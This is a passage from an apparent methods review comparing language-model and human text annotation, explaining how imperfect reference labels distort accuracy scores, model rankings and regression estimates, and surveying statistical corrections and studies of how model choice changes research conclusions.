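The main evidence against the claim that machines generally label better than people is Pangakis and Wolken's test of GPT-4 on 27 published tasks, where F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarising, but poorly when it had to tell national, racial and religious identities apart or infer the context of a conversation. Rewriting the prompts after examining GPT-4's errors usually helped only a little.

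GPT-4 tended to label more texts yes than people did. Its median recall was 0.83 and its median precision 0.65, so it found most of the texts that people had labelled yes and added many that they hadn't. Either GPT-4 applied the labels too readily or people had missed texts that should have been labelled yes. Liu's judge found both kinds of error in the teacher messages, depending on the label.

Some of the human labels may have been hard for anyone to reproduce. One of the 27 tasks was to sort the Cold War texts on which Nakamura's students agreed so poorly with one another when they used a short codebook. Other tasks may have had much better labels, and a low F1 alone doesn't show which tasks had unreliable ones.

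The small BERT classifiers that Pangakis and Wolken trained on the human labels needed many examples to outperform GPT-4. Trained on 250 examples, BERT did worse than GPT-4 on 18 of the 27 tasks. Trained on 1,000, it did better on ten of the 14 tasks that had that many. Törnberg objects to such comparisons because a classifier trained on the coders' labels also learns their errors, and is then credited for repeating them. It is unknown how much of BERT's lead comes from such errors.

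GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of how well current models label. Its unevenness may persist in later models, since the models in the 2026 study did much better than people on some labels and much worse on others, with the same messages and codebook. But those figures combine Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku, so they may exaggerate how uneven the best models are.

### Tasks on which models have been shown to do better

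Machines can most clearly be shown to label better than people when the task is to infer a recorded fact from a short text. GPT-4 beat political scientists at guessing American politicians' parties from their messages, and the guesses were checked against the politicians' actual parties rather than anyone's reading of the messages. Törnberg cautions that the result may not carry over to other annotation tasks.

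There is also good evidence that models can label better than crowd workers and students when finding names in news articles, sorting tweets by topic or stance, and detecting political criticism. Although the answer keys came from people, the models' leads were large, and crowd workers and students agreed so poorly with one another that many of their labels must have been wrong. This is enough reason to stop using such labels as a gold standard on similar tasks when a good model is available.

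The evidence supports the view that trained annotators who apply a detailed codebook label about as well as the better models. A researcher with a codebook like the one for goal specificity can't assume that either the annotators or the models are better, and which is better may differ between labels in the same codebook.

None of these studies shows that a model labels better than experts who have time to discuss each text. Törnberg's experts voted without deliberating. Bermejo's experts deliberated, but their conclusions became the answer key, so no model could score higher than they did. A fair test would need either several outside judges to compare such experts' labels with a current model's without knowing which were which, or a statistical argument like the one *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proposes. Until there is such a test, Bisbee and Spirling's proposal to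 let a leading model supply the gold standard is easier to defend when the alternative is a crowd worker than when it is a panel of experts.

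## How an unreliable standard changes scores and rankings

A model that labels more accurately than the experts who produced the reference labels loses a point every time it is right and they are wrong. The size of this distortion depends on how often the reference labels are wrong and whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### When mistakes are independent

Take a yes/no task in which every text has one correct label. The model is right with probability a and the reference label with probability h. Suppose their mistakes are independent. As with two human annotators, the labels match when both are right, with probability ah, or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − h). So

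measured accuracy = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

which rearranges to

measured accuracy = (1 − h) + a(2h − 1)

Errors in the reference labels shrink the measured difference between two models. If h is the share of reference labels that are correct, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 2h − 1. When 85% of the labels are correct, this factor is 0.70. A model that is 95% accurate then scores 81.5% and one that is 85% accurate scores 74.5%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy appears as a seven-point difference in scores.

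| Reference labels that are right | Score of a 95% accurate model | Score of an 85% accurate model | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 10 points |
| 95% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 9 points |
| 85% | 81.5% | 74.5% | 7 points |
| 70% | 68.0% | 64.0% | 4 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | none |

The better model stays ahead as long as more than half of the reference labels are right. A researcher who only wants to pick the better model can therefore use mediocre labels, but needs more of them. With 85% of the reference labels right, telling these two models apart takes about twice as many texts as it would with perfect labels, assuming the two models' mistakes are also unrelated to each other.

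The scores are much less trustworthy than the ranking. A perfect model would score 85% here, and a project that required 90% would reject it. A second human annotator who was also 85% accurate would score 74.5%. If errors are independent, a model that outscores a human annotator is also more accurate, and the gap in accuracy is larger than the gap in scores.

Errors in the reference labels can lower F1 more than accuracy when yeses are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts should get a yes, and the reference labels are right on 95% of the yeses and 95% of the noes. The reference then contains 95 correct yeses and 45 false ones. A perfect model says yes to 100 texts and matches 95 of the 140 reference yeses. Its accuracy and precision are both 0.95, but its recall is 0.68 and its F1 is 0.79. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model misses about a third of the yeses.

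Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (2022) derives formulas for how accurate the new test appears in such a comparison. The formulas assume that the two tests make mistakes independently, which according to the paper is reasonable if, for example, they work by different mechanisms. Independence is harder to assume when a language model and a human annotator read the same text with the same codebook.

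### When the model shares the reference's mistakes

Mistakes in the reference labels usually make a classifier look worse than it is if they are independent of the classifier's own mistakes. According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (2023), they make it look better if the two sets of mistakes are strongly correlated. A worse model can therefore score higher than a better one if it shares the reference's mistakes and the better one doesn't.

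Suppose the reference labels are wrong on 15 of 100 texts. Model A is 95% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reference's. Model B matches the reference on 80 of the 85 correctly labeled texts and 12 of the 15 mislabeled ones.

| | Model A (on average) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the 85 correct reference labels | 80.75 | 80 |
| Matches with the 15 wrong reference labels | 0.75 | 12 |
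| Measured score | 81.5% | 92% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 83% |

The models do almost equally well on the 85 texts with correct reference labels. On the other 15, Model B gets credit for 12 wrong labels, while Model A loses about 14 points for being right. For any model on a yes/no task with 100 texts,

measured score = true accuracy + mistakes shared with the reference − reference mistakes avoided

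Model B's score is 83 + 12 − 3 = 92. If two models share the same number of the reference's mistakes, both scores shift by the same amount and the gap between them stays correct. The ranking reverses when the less accurate model shares enough additional mistakes. Model B is 12 points less accurate than Model A, so it scores higher than Model A once it shares over six more of the reference's mistakes per 100 texts than Model A does.

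*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (2015) similarly reports that, in a simulation of medical tests, the estimated difference between two tests was usually fairly close to the true difference, even with an imperfect reference. The estimate was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other test's were not.

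Text classification can easily meet that condition. A classifier trained on a project's human labels learns the annotators' habits, while a language model that has only the codebook doesn't. Pangakis and Wolken compared two such models, BERT and GPT-4, and Törnberg's objection to such comparisons is, in effect, that BERT may be Model B. Using a leading language model as the standard would instead raise the scores of cheaper models that share its mistakes and lower those of careful human annotators who don't.

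A researcher who knows h can solve the first formula for the model's true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1)

For Model A this gives (0.815 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.95, which is right. For Model B it gives 1.10, an impossible accuracy of 110%, which shows that Model B shares mistakes with the reference labels. Only 85 of those labels are right, so at least seven of Model B's 92 matches must be with wrong ones. But if Model B had scored 80%, the formula would have given a believable figure whether or not the mistakes were independent. Few projects could attempt the correction, because most papers in the survey by Klie and colleagues gave no error rate for their labels.

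Another common fix is to recheck the texts where the model and the human gold standard disagree. *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, tests this with simulated annotators who are each right 80% of the time. Two of them label 100 texts, and a third settles their disagreements to produce the gold standard. One simulated model is slightly better than a single annotator, and another is slightly worse. Their recall, the share of "yes" texts they find, is 0.81 and 0.77 against the true labels, but only 0.63 for both against the gold standard. When the true label replaces the gold label wherever a model and the gold standard disagree, recall rises to 0.81 for the better model and 0.79 for the worse one.

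The worse model's score is now too high, because nobody rechecks the texts where it and the reference made the same mistake. The overestimate is small, and these are single runs on 100 texts, so chance affects the exact figures. It can be much larger when a model shares many of the reference's mistakes. If a flawless judge rechecked each model's disagreements with the reference, Model B's score would rise to 95% and Model A's would be 95.75%, although the true gap is 12 points. Rechecking every text on which either model differs from the reference would work much better, because Model A disagrees with the reference on most of the texts that Model B and the reference both got wrong.

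### Simulated annotators

In a real project nobody knows the true labels, so researchers use simulations to study how far human labels mislead them. *In Validations We Trust?* (Song, Tolochko and colleagues, 2020) reports large-scale simulations of studies that use human labels to check an automated method. They varied the quality of the human labels and compared the method's apparent performance with its performance against the true labels. Failing to ensure that the human labels were good substantially increased the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion about the method.

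Chan and Sältzer (2020) wrote *oolong*, a program for checking automated text analysis. They suggest having at least two people label the same sample, and the program reports how well the labelers agree, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, beside the method's score.

Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023), in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*, separated the kinds of mistake. They simulated 1,000 documents, a fifth of which should get a yes. Three features of each document determined its true label, and five simulated annotators judged the documents from the same features. The annotators could go wrong in three ways:

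- Random slips were unrelated to anything in the document.
- Individual biases made each annotator give some feature too much or too little weight, but different annotators erred in different directions.
- Joint biases made all the annotators misjudge the features in a similar way.

For each kind of mistake, Oschatz and colleagues tried 21 levels of random error and ran each combination 1,000 times. Alpha was a poor guide to accuracy unless one knew the kind of mistake behind it. Joint biases lowered the true F1 at every level of alpha. Individual biases tended to cancel out, so they did less harm than random slips at the same alpha.

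They then trained a simple classifier on the human labels and scored it twice, against human labels it had not seen and against the true labels. The first score is the only one that a real researcher would have. They compared three ways of producing the labels for training and testing:

| Method | Effect on the classifier's apparent F1 |
|---|---|
| One annotator per document | Slightly too low |
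| Majority vote | Slightly too low |
| Keep only documents on which all annotators agree | Too high, sometimes by a wide margin |

The third method, dropping disputed texts, distorted scores the most. With joint biases and an alpha of 0.4, the apparent F1 was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the true F1 on average, and up to 0.5 higher in the worst runs. Oschatz and colleagues think this happens because only the simple cases remain. The method looks like quality control, and the project that built a gold standard of software developers' posts used a milder version of it.

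The number of annotators mattered less. Repeating the analysis with three annotators instead of five gave very similar results. Oschatz and colleagues recommend either one annotator per document or a majority vote, along with an alpha of at least 0.8. They also advise hiding each post's author from annotators, to keep political sympathies out of the labels, and adding annotators with different leanings if the current ones seem to share a bias.

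In these simulations, the gap between apparent and true F1 closed as alpha rose, but this is reassuring only for biases like those simulated. A classifier trained and tested on labels from the numeral rule would have a perfect apparent score. The simulated classifier also learned from the same annotators whose labels were later used to score it. A language model working from a codebook has not learned from those annotators, so it has less opportunity to benefit from their habits, and errors in the reference labels are more likely to lower its score.

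### Scoring experts as coin tosses

All these calculations assume a true label. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. They start from the usual evaluation method, which treats the majority label of several experts as the correct answer, and ask how well another expert should expect to score against that label.

Suppose three of five radiologists see a finding on an X-ray. A sixth radiologist with similar training should have about a 60% chance of siding with the majority. Elangovan and colleagues treat this as the toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so the expert's expected accuracy is p, the share of peers who back the majority label.

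If three in five experts backed the majority label on each of 100 yes/no questions, an expert would have about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80% or more. If nine in ten backed each label, the chance would be 99%. Someone guessing at random would expect to score 50% in either case. The expert's expected lead over the guesser would be 40 points with nine-in-ten agreement but only ten with three-in-five agreement, and it would vanish as opinion approached an even split. On a test of only ten questions, the guesser would have a 5% chance of getting at least eight right.

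For F1, the expected score also depends on m, the share of items whose majority label is yes:

expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p)

When p is 0.9 and yeses and noes are equally common, an expert should expect an F1 of 0.90. If only 1% of the items are yeses, the same expert should expect 0.15, because false alarms on the many noes far outnumber the correct yeses.

The model requires several opinions on each item. If only one expert has labelled an X-ray, p is unknown, and setting it to 1 would be a mistake. Setting p to 1 would also be a mistake when an adjudicator has settled a dispute between two doctors. Elangovan and colleagues count the adjudicator as one more expert, since a different one might have decided the other way. On that view, most of the gold standards in the earlier sections, including the party manifestos with one official label each, can't be used to work out what score a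 good annotator should get.

Even five opinions are a small sample. If experts in general were evenly divided on an X-ray, five of them would still all agree about 6% of the time. The share of five votes can therefore differ from the chance that a sixth expert agrees, so the model needs testing against the opinions of experts who didn't help set the standard.

### The chest X-ray test

Elangovan and colleagues compared radiologists with AI models on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had independently checked 500 X-rays for nine findings, and their majority vote served as the reference. Three other radiologists had read the same X-rays. The researchers also had four general-purpose models label them: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.1, all of which newer releases have since overtaken. They then scored the three radiologists and the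 four models separately on X-rays where the reference vote was 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0.

The coin-toss model predicts an accuracy of 60% on the 3–2 splits, close to the 63% that the three additional radiologists averaged. On unanimous X-rays, they averaged 95%. Their F1 fell from 0.89 on unanimous X-rays to 0.55 on the 3–2 splits, but the 0.89 excludes four findings that were rare among the unanimous X-rays. Including those findings lowers it to 0.71, so accuracy gives a cleaner comparison.

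On the 3–2 splits, the radiologists' average F1 lead over the models dropped to nearly zero. Three findings show how this happened. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers, and "lung opacity" is an area of the lung that looks abnormally white.

| Finding | Reference vote | X-rays | Radiologists' F1 | Gemini 3's F1 | GPT-5.1's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 5–0 | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
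| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Lung opacity | 5–0 | 269 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Enlarged heart | 5–0 | 162 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Support devices are the most convincing case. The models were far worse than the radiologists at spotting devices when all five reference radiologists agreed, but slightly better on the disputed X-rays. The ranking changed because the radiologists' score fell sharply on the disputed X-rays, while the models' score hardly changed.

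The models' small lead in F1 there means very little. A program that answered yes to every disputed X-ray would have had an F1 of about 0.73 for support devices, 0.68 for lung opacity and 0.67 for an enlarged heart, at least as high as the radiologists' each time. When half the correct answers are yes, answering yes often tends to produce a high F1. The radiologists' accuracy on the disputed X-rays was still three to ten percentage points higher than that of these two models, although chance can have a large effect in samples this small.

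The result for enlarged hearts is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on very few positive cases. Across all 500 X-rays, Gemini 3 nearly tied with the radiologists, with an F1 of 0.66 against their 0.68. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, its F1 was 35 points lower than theirs, which Elangovan and colleagues present as a weakness that the overall score had hidden. But only six of those 162 showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and wrongly reported an enlarged heart in about 13 others. Its accuracy on the unanimous X-rays was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists, a gap no larger than on the 4–1 splits.

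Disagreement among the reference radiologists also made comparisons between models less clear. On X-rays where the radiologists were unanimous, Gemini 3 did better than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where they split 3–2, the older model appeared slightly better, though this may well be chance.

Text data gave a similar result on a much larger scale. In MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, five people had judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

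| Model | Accuracy where all five people agreed (5,759 pairs) | Accuracy where only three agreed (1,599 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 89% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75% | 55% |
| Mistral | 69% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gap between best and worst shrinks from 20 points to 11. The factor 2h − 1 predicts this kind of shrinkage.

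The paper's comparisons with people are less informative outside the X-rays, because the sentence pairs and a collection of about 200,000 mammograms had no independent annotators to compare with the models. Elangovan and colleagues therefore simulated a human by drawing labels at random from those used to create the reference. This simulated human automatically scores 100% wherever the annotators were unanimous, so the models' lower scores there can't show that a real doctor or reader would have done better.

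### Reporting scores by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers score a model separately at each level of expert agreement when the experts' own scores are low. For yes/no tasks, they consider an overall score below 80% unreliable for judging a model. Researchers should also report how many experts labelled each item, how many items each group contains and what share of those items are labelled yes.

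Scoring a model separately on items grouped by annotator agreement is more informative than giving a single score. If a model fails on items that no expert finds difficult, differences of opinion about the labels can't explain the failure, which an average over many disputed items can hide. This method requires several annotators per item, which many projects have avoided paying for. Researchers also have to publish the scores for every group. Reporting only the unanimous group would repeat the mistake that Oschatz and colleagues found most damaging, since a score on easy texts overstates how well a classifier will do on the rest.

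Annotators can all agree on a wrong label, so selecting texts by agreement can concentrate the mistakes they share. Suppose a tenth of the texts mislead all five annotators into giving the same wrong label, and each annotator is independently right 80% of the time on the rest. The five agree on every misleading text but on only about a third of the ordinary ones, so misleading texts make up a quarter of the unanimous group. Scored against the majority label, a perfect model would get about 85% on the whole collection but only 75% on the unanimous texts. Even if annotators were right 95% of the time on ordinary texts, an eighth of the unanimous group would be misleading.

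Nobody knows how common such texts are, but in the manifesto data the three trained students sometimes agreed on a label that differed from the official one. A model that gave the official label for those texts would score badly on "clear" items if the students' labels were the standard, and well if the expert's were.

Scores on disputed items are also hard to interpret. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that a classifier may outscore people on them by luck, and they apply this explanation to the simulation by Richie and colleagues. But that simulation averaged scores over 100 runs, so luck is a poor explanation. The classifier led because it always chose the more likely label, which need not be the correct one.

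If the disputed items have correct answers and the majority is right on 60% of them, the factor 2h − 1 is 0.2. With independent mistakes, a perfect model would score 60% and a model that is right 80% of the time would score 56%. Surpassing the experts on hard cases would therefore bring a model almost no increase in its score, although those are the cases where it has the most room to surpass them. If the disputed items have no single correct answer, low scores on them don't reflect mistakes by the model or the experts, and no model can be more accurate than the experts on those items.

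A later scan or the course of the illness can sometimes show whether an X-ray was labeled correctly, but there is no comparable check on a rating of the geography student's goal. If three annotators give the goal a 2 and two give it a 1, a model that answers 1 is marked wrong, and its score on items with that level of agreement can't show whether 1 was the wrong rating.

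## How the choice of standard changes research findings

Social scientists usually use labels to compute a downstream estimate, a statistical result such as how much longer students study when they set themselves a specific goal. Labelling errors can distort this estimate even if the classifier scores well, and anyone who tries to remove the distortion has to decide whose labels are correct.

### How labelling errors bias a regression

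A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one or more predictors. The simplest kind is

outcome = constant + β × label + everything else

where the coefficient β is the effect the researcher wants to know. If the label is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the usual estimate of β is the average outcome among the yeses minus the average outcome among the noes. Suppose half of a large group of students set specific goals and study ten hours a week on average, while the other half study six. With correct labels, β is four hours.

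Suppose an annotator labels 85% of each group's goals correctly and makes random mistakes on the rest. Of the students whose goals are labeled yes, 85% belong to the ten-hour group and 15% to the six-hour group, so they average 9.4 hours. The students whose goals are labeled no average 6.6. The estimate of β is therefore 2.8 hours, 70% of its true size. In this example, the estimate is the true β multiplied by 2h − 1, where h is the share of correct labels. The same factor narrows the gap between two classifiers' scores.

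Annotation errors distort the estimate more when a label is rare. If only 5% of the students set specific goals and the annotator is still right 85% of the time on both groups, fewer than a quarter of the goals labelled specific are actually specific, and the estimate drops to 0.9 hours.

The label can also be the outcome, as when a researcher asks whether students who got a reminder set specific goals more often. If each label is correct with probability h, random errors shrink the difference between the two groups to 2h − 1 times its true size, even if specific goals are rare.

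Labelling errors can create or inflate an effect as well as hide one. Many researchers conclude that they can only hide effects, which TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call a widespread misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. The belief is true of a linear regression with one predictor and random errors, but it can fail when there is a second predictor. Suppose motivated students set more specific goals and also study more, and a researcher regresses study time on goal specificity and a noisy label for motivation. The regression removes only part of motivation's influence and attributes the rest to goal specificity, so the coefficient for specificity is too large.

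Labelling errors that depend on other variables in a regression can bias its coefficients in either direction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues demonstrate this with 448,000 news-site comments that people had labelled for toxicity. Perspective, a toxicity classifier that communication researchers often use, had an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79 against the human labels. But it was somewhat more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues predicted toxicity from likes and identity disclosure, they found a small negative effect of likes using Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect using the human labels.

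TeBlunthuis and colleagues acknowledge that these are errors only if the human labels are right. Annotators who hesitated to call such comments toxic would have produced the same pattern.

### Correcting the model with a random sample

The standard repair has two versions, both from 2023: prediction-powered inference, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, and design-based supervised learning, by Egami and colleagues. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes both as ways of anchoring a large set of model labels with a small set of human ones. The model labels every text, people label a random sample, and the researcher uses the sample to subtract the model's average error. For an average, the formula is

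corrected average = average model label on all texts + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose a model labels 60% of 10,000 student goals as specific. People then label a random sample of 200 of these goals. They reject the "specific" label for 24 goals and add it to four others. The average difference, human minus model, is (4 − 24) / 200, or −0.10, so the corrected share of specific goals is 50%.

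If the model also called 60% of the sample specific, the 200 human labels alone would give 50% too. Including the model's labels makes the estimate more precise. It cuts the 95% margin of error from seven percentage points to about five, which would otherwise take nearly 200 more hand-labelled goals. Ludwig and colleagues likewise report that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the human sample alone.

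A poor model can make the estimate less precise. In this example, it would do so if it disagreed with the people on more than a quarter of the goals, with equally many disagreements in each direction. Some later methods prevent this by estimating from the data how much to rely on the model. *Regression for the Mean* develops versions for projects that can afford only a few human labels.

Design-based supervised learning makes the correction text by text, so that the results can go into a regression. Each text in the human sample gets the value

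model label + (human label − model label) / π

where π is the text's chance of selection. All other texts keep the model's label. In the example, π is 200 / 10,000, or 0.02, so a goal that the model called specific and the human annotator didn't gets 1 − 1/0.02 = −49. That is an absurd score for one goal, but each goal in the sample stands for 50 in the collection, and the average over all 10,000 is again 50%. The method works however bad the model is, provided the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and no text's chance is zero or close to it.

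TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a different method. It uses the sample to estimate how the classifier's errors depend on the other variables, then finds the coefficients that best fit all the data. In their simulations, it worked whether the errors were random or systematic and whether the labels were used as predictors or outcomes. Three older methods each failed in at least one of those situations. Of 48 studies that used trained text classifiers between 2013 and 2021, only one corrected for classifier errors.

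All these methods need people to label the sample without seeing the model's answers. In an experiment with 350 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. If annotators in the goals example adopted the model's answer on half the goals where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, the average difference would be −0.05 instead of −0.10, and the corrected share would be 55% instead of 50%.

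### What the correction recovers

The model's average label in a random sample is the same as in the whole collection, apart from chance. The model's labels therefore cancel out of the formula on average, leaving the average human label. The correction estimates what people would have found if they had labelled every text, which is accurate only if their errors cancel out.

If the human annotators in the goals example were too strict and the model was right about every goal, the correction replaced a correct 60% with a wrong 50%. A bigger sample would then only make the researcher more confident in the wrong number.

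Advertising studies that rely on research assistants can cover hundreds of ads, not thousands, and the labels are costly and noisy, according to Southern Methodist University's *Are AI Models Smart Enough Yet to Measure Ad Performance?* (2026). In *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025) collected human labels for more than 10,000 television ads and related them to quality ratings from a panel of over 500 consumers. They at first used the human labels as the benchmark. On some features, off-the-shelf models matched these labels poorly and produced significant effects in the opposite direction from those found with the human labels.

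Overgoor and colleagues then trained a model on the human labels. On many features, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another on average. Its labels also revealed significant effects that the human labels had not, a difference they attributed to noise in the human labels. This makes it hard to justify using those labels as the benchmark.

A later version of the paper, *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, treats the human and model labels as two noisy measurements. Its main result concerns reliability, which here means the share of the variation in people's ratings that reflects real differences between ads:

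reliability = variance of the true values / variance of the ratings

Suppose people rate on a numeric scale how much an ad tells a story, and each rating is the true value plus a random error that has nothing to do with the true value or the outcome. Statisticians call this classical error. Let the true values have a variance of 0.7 and the errors 0.3, for a reliability of 0.7. If one more point of storytelling raises an ad's quality score by ten points, then

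coefficient from human ratings = covariance of rating and outcome / variance of ratings = (10 × 0.7) / 1.0 = 7

When ratings have classical errors, the estimated coefficient equals the true one multiplied by the ratings' reliability. If the true coefficient is 10, human ratings with a reliability of 0.7 would give an estimate of 7, and a model's ratings with a reliability of 0.9 would give 9. Correcting the model's estimate with human ratings would move it from 9 to 7, further from the true value. Having people rate 2,000 ads instead of 200 would narrow the margin of error around 7 but would not bring the estimate closer to 10.

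Overgoor and colleagues confirmed the result in a simulation and then looked for it in 10,489 nationally aired ads with 14,164 human annotations. Nobody knows the true coefficients for real ads, so they compared the coefficients from both sets of labels with a proxy that adjusts for unreliability. The uncorrected model coefficients were sometimes closer to this proxy than the human ones, especially for features on which people disagreed most. This is suggestive, but an adjustment based on how much people disagree can't remove errors they share. Overgoor and colleagues also warn that the usual validation scores make such features hard to identify.

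The reliability formula doesn't apply directly to yes/no labels because it assumes classical error, which is independent of the true value. An annotator can only mislabel a true yes as a no and a true no as a yes, so the error depends on the true value. When the label is evenly split and both kinds of error are equally likely, labelling errors multiply the coefficient by 2h − 1, as in the study-time example.

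### Adding a second human annotator

*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* also proposes a remedy that needs a second, independent annotator for ads whose outcomes are known. The idea is to use one person's ratings to filter the noise out of the other's, a technique called instrumental variables. In its simplest form,

β = covariance of outcome and second rating / covariance of first and second ratings

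Two people's random errors are uncorrelated with each other, so they drop out of the denominator, and uncorrelated with the outcome, so they drop out of the numerator. In the storytelling example, the formula gives (10 × 0.7) / 0.7 = 10, the true effect.

The remedy depends on two main assumptions that the ratings alone can't confirm. One is that the two annotators make independent errors. If half of the error variance comes from shared misreadings, the denominator rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and the estimate falls to 8.2. People who trained together on one codebook could easily have that much error in common. The other assumption is that the second annotator's errors are unrelated to the outcome. An annotator who enjoys an ad may be more likely to see a story in it, and if consumers enjoy the ad too, the estimate will be too high.

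Yes/no labels cause a problem here too. If two annotators each label 85% of the evenly split student goals correctly and make independent mistakes, their labels have a correlation of only 0.49. The formula divides the human estimate of 2.8 hours by 0.49 and gets 5.7 hours, although the true difference is four. A researcher could still report 2.8 and 5.7 hours as lower and upper limits, but should not treat 5.7 as a corrected estimate.

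The remedy is also least reliable when it is most needed, which is when two annotators barely agree. The denominator is then close to zero, so small chance changes in it change the estimate a lot. Most projects would also have to collect more labels. In the advertising data, for example, if each of the 14,164 annotations is one person's work on one ad, no more than about a third of the ads can have had a second annotator.

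### How often model labels change a conclusion

The case for keeping human labels rests largely on how findings change without them. In the biggest test, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, with at least five prompts for each task. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

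The study counted a difference between two groups as significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Uncorrected model labels showed a significant difference in 30 to 38% of the tests where human labels showed none. Even the best models missed about a third of the significant differences that the human labels showed. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study but now several generations old, led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

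Human labels protected much better against false positives. Using only a random sample of 100 human labels gave a false-positive rate of around 10%. With the same number of human labels, confidence-driven inference, a correction method that chooses which texts people should label, reduced the rate to the intended 5%. But correction methods missed real differences more often than simply mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%.

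All of these figures, except those for a few tasks with objective answers, are calculated by treating the human labels as correct. Where several people had labelled a text, Baumann and colleagues dropped it if they disagreed, and treated the remaining labels as free of error. At least a dozen of the 37 tasks had only one label per text, so disagreement could not reveal any mistakes. This method favours human labels, because a sample of 100 is drawn from the same labels that are treated as correct and can mislead only by being small, while a model can be marked wrong on any text.

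Noise in the human labels could also cause a model's correct findings to be counted as false positives. Suppose the correct label is "yes" for 50% of the texts in one group of 500 and 42% in another. A perfect model would typically find a significant difference (p = 0.01). If people label 85% of the texts correctly, their labels would typically show a gap of only 5.6 points, which is not significant (p = 0.08). Baumann's method would then record the model's correct conclusion as an error. A model can also be wrongly counted as missing a difference. If annotators judge one party's manifestos by a stricter standard, their labels can show a difference that doesn't exist, and a model that correctly finds none would appear to have missed it.

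Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that human error could make their figures too high or too low. Dropping disputed texts may also have made the models look safer than they are, since it leaves mostly easy texts, as in the simulations by Oschatz and colleagues.

Human error can't explain every disagreement between models and human labels. Some models did worst on tasks that included identifying the political leaning of tweets, for which Baumann and colleagues had an objectively correct label. The models also contradicted one another. For 94% of the hypotheses on which human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference, and for nearly all of these hypotheses another combination did not. These conflicting conclusions about the same texts can't both be right, whichever standard is used. A few false positives would be expected with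 around 100 combinations, but at least one combination still produced a significant difference for about 70% of the hypotheses when Baumann and colleagues used only the seven best models.

A researcher could in principle try different human annotators in the same way, as Baumann and colleagues note, but hiring 100 teams is expensive, while rewriting a prompt costs almost nothing.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) had 15 models relabel the data from 14 political science articles, whose original labels came from people or older classifiers. Agreement, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 between the models and the original labels, and from 0.16 to 0.69 among the models. According to *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, a set of notes on the study, 37% of the estimates differed from the original in sign or statistical significance.

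Yang and colleagues treat people, older classifiers and language models as annotators who can all be wrong, so the 37% is not an error rate. But in some cases, changing only the model moved the estimate from strongly negative to strongly positive, so at least one of those models must have been badly wrong. In a summary of the results, Yang (2025) adds that design-based supervised learning can reduce the bias, but needs 600 to 1,000 or more reference labels before the gain is worth the lost precision. That is several times the few hundred texts a project might label by hand.

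The problem persists in newer models. Economists who study AI and jobs often have a language model rate how far AI could affect the tasks in each occupation. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the most widely used rating instructions to three leading models. One model's average rating was 3.6 times another's, and agreement between two models was as low as 57%.

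Yin and colleagues then compared how employment-related outcomes changed in more and less exposed groups. Depending on which model supplied the ratings, the effect for individuals varied 2.4-fold, and the effect for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant. The county results conflict less than they seem to, since an estimate that isn't significant may be compatible with a small negative effect. Human ratings might not settle the matter either. Someone rating how AI can affect an accountant's work has to guess at the abilities of systems that keep changing, so people might disagree as much as the models do.

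### Why Bisbee and Spirling found less damage

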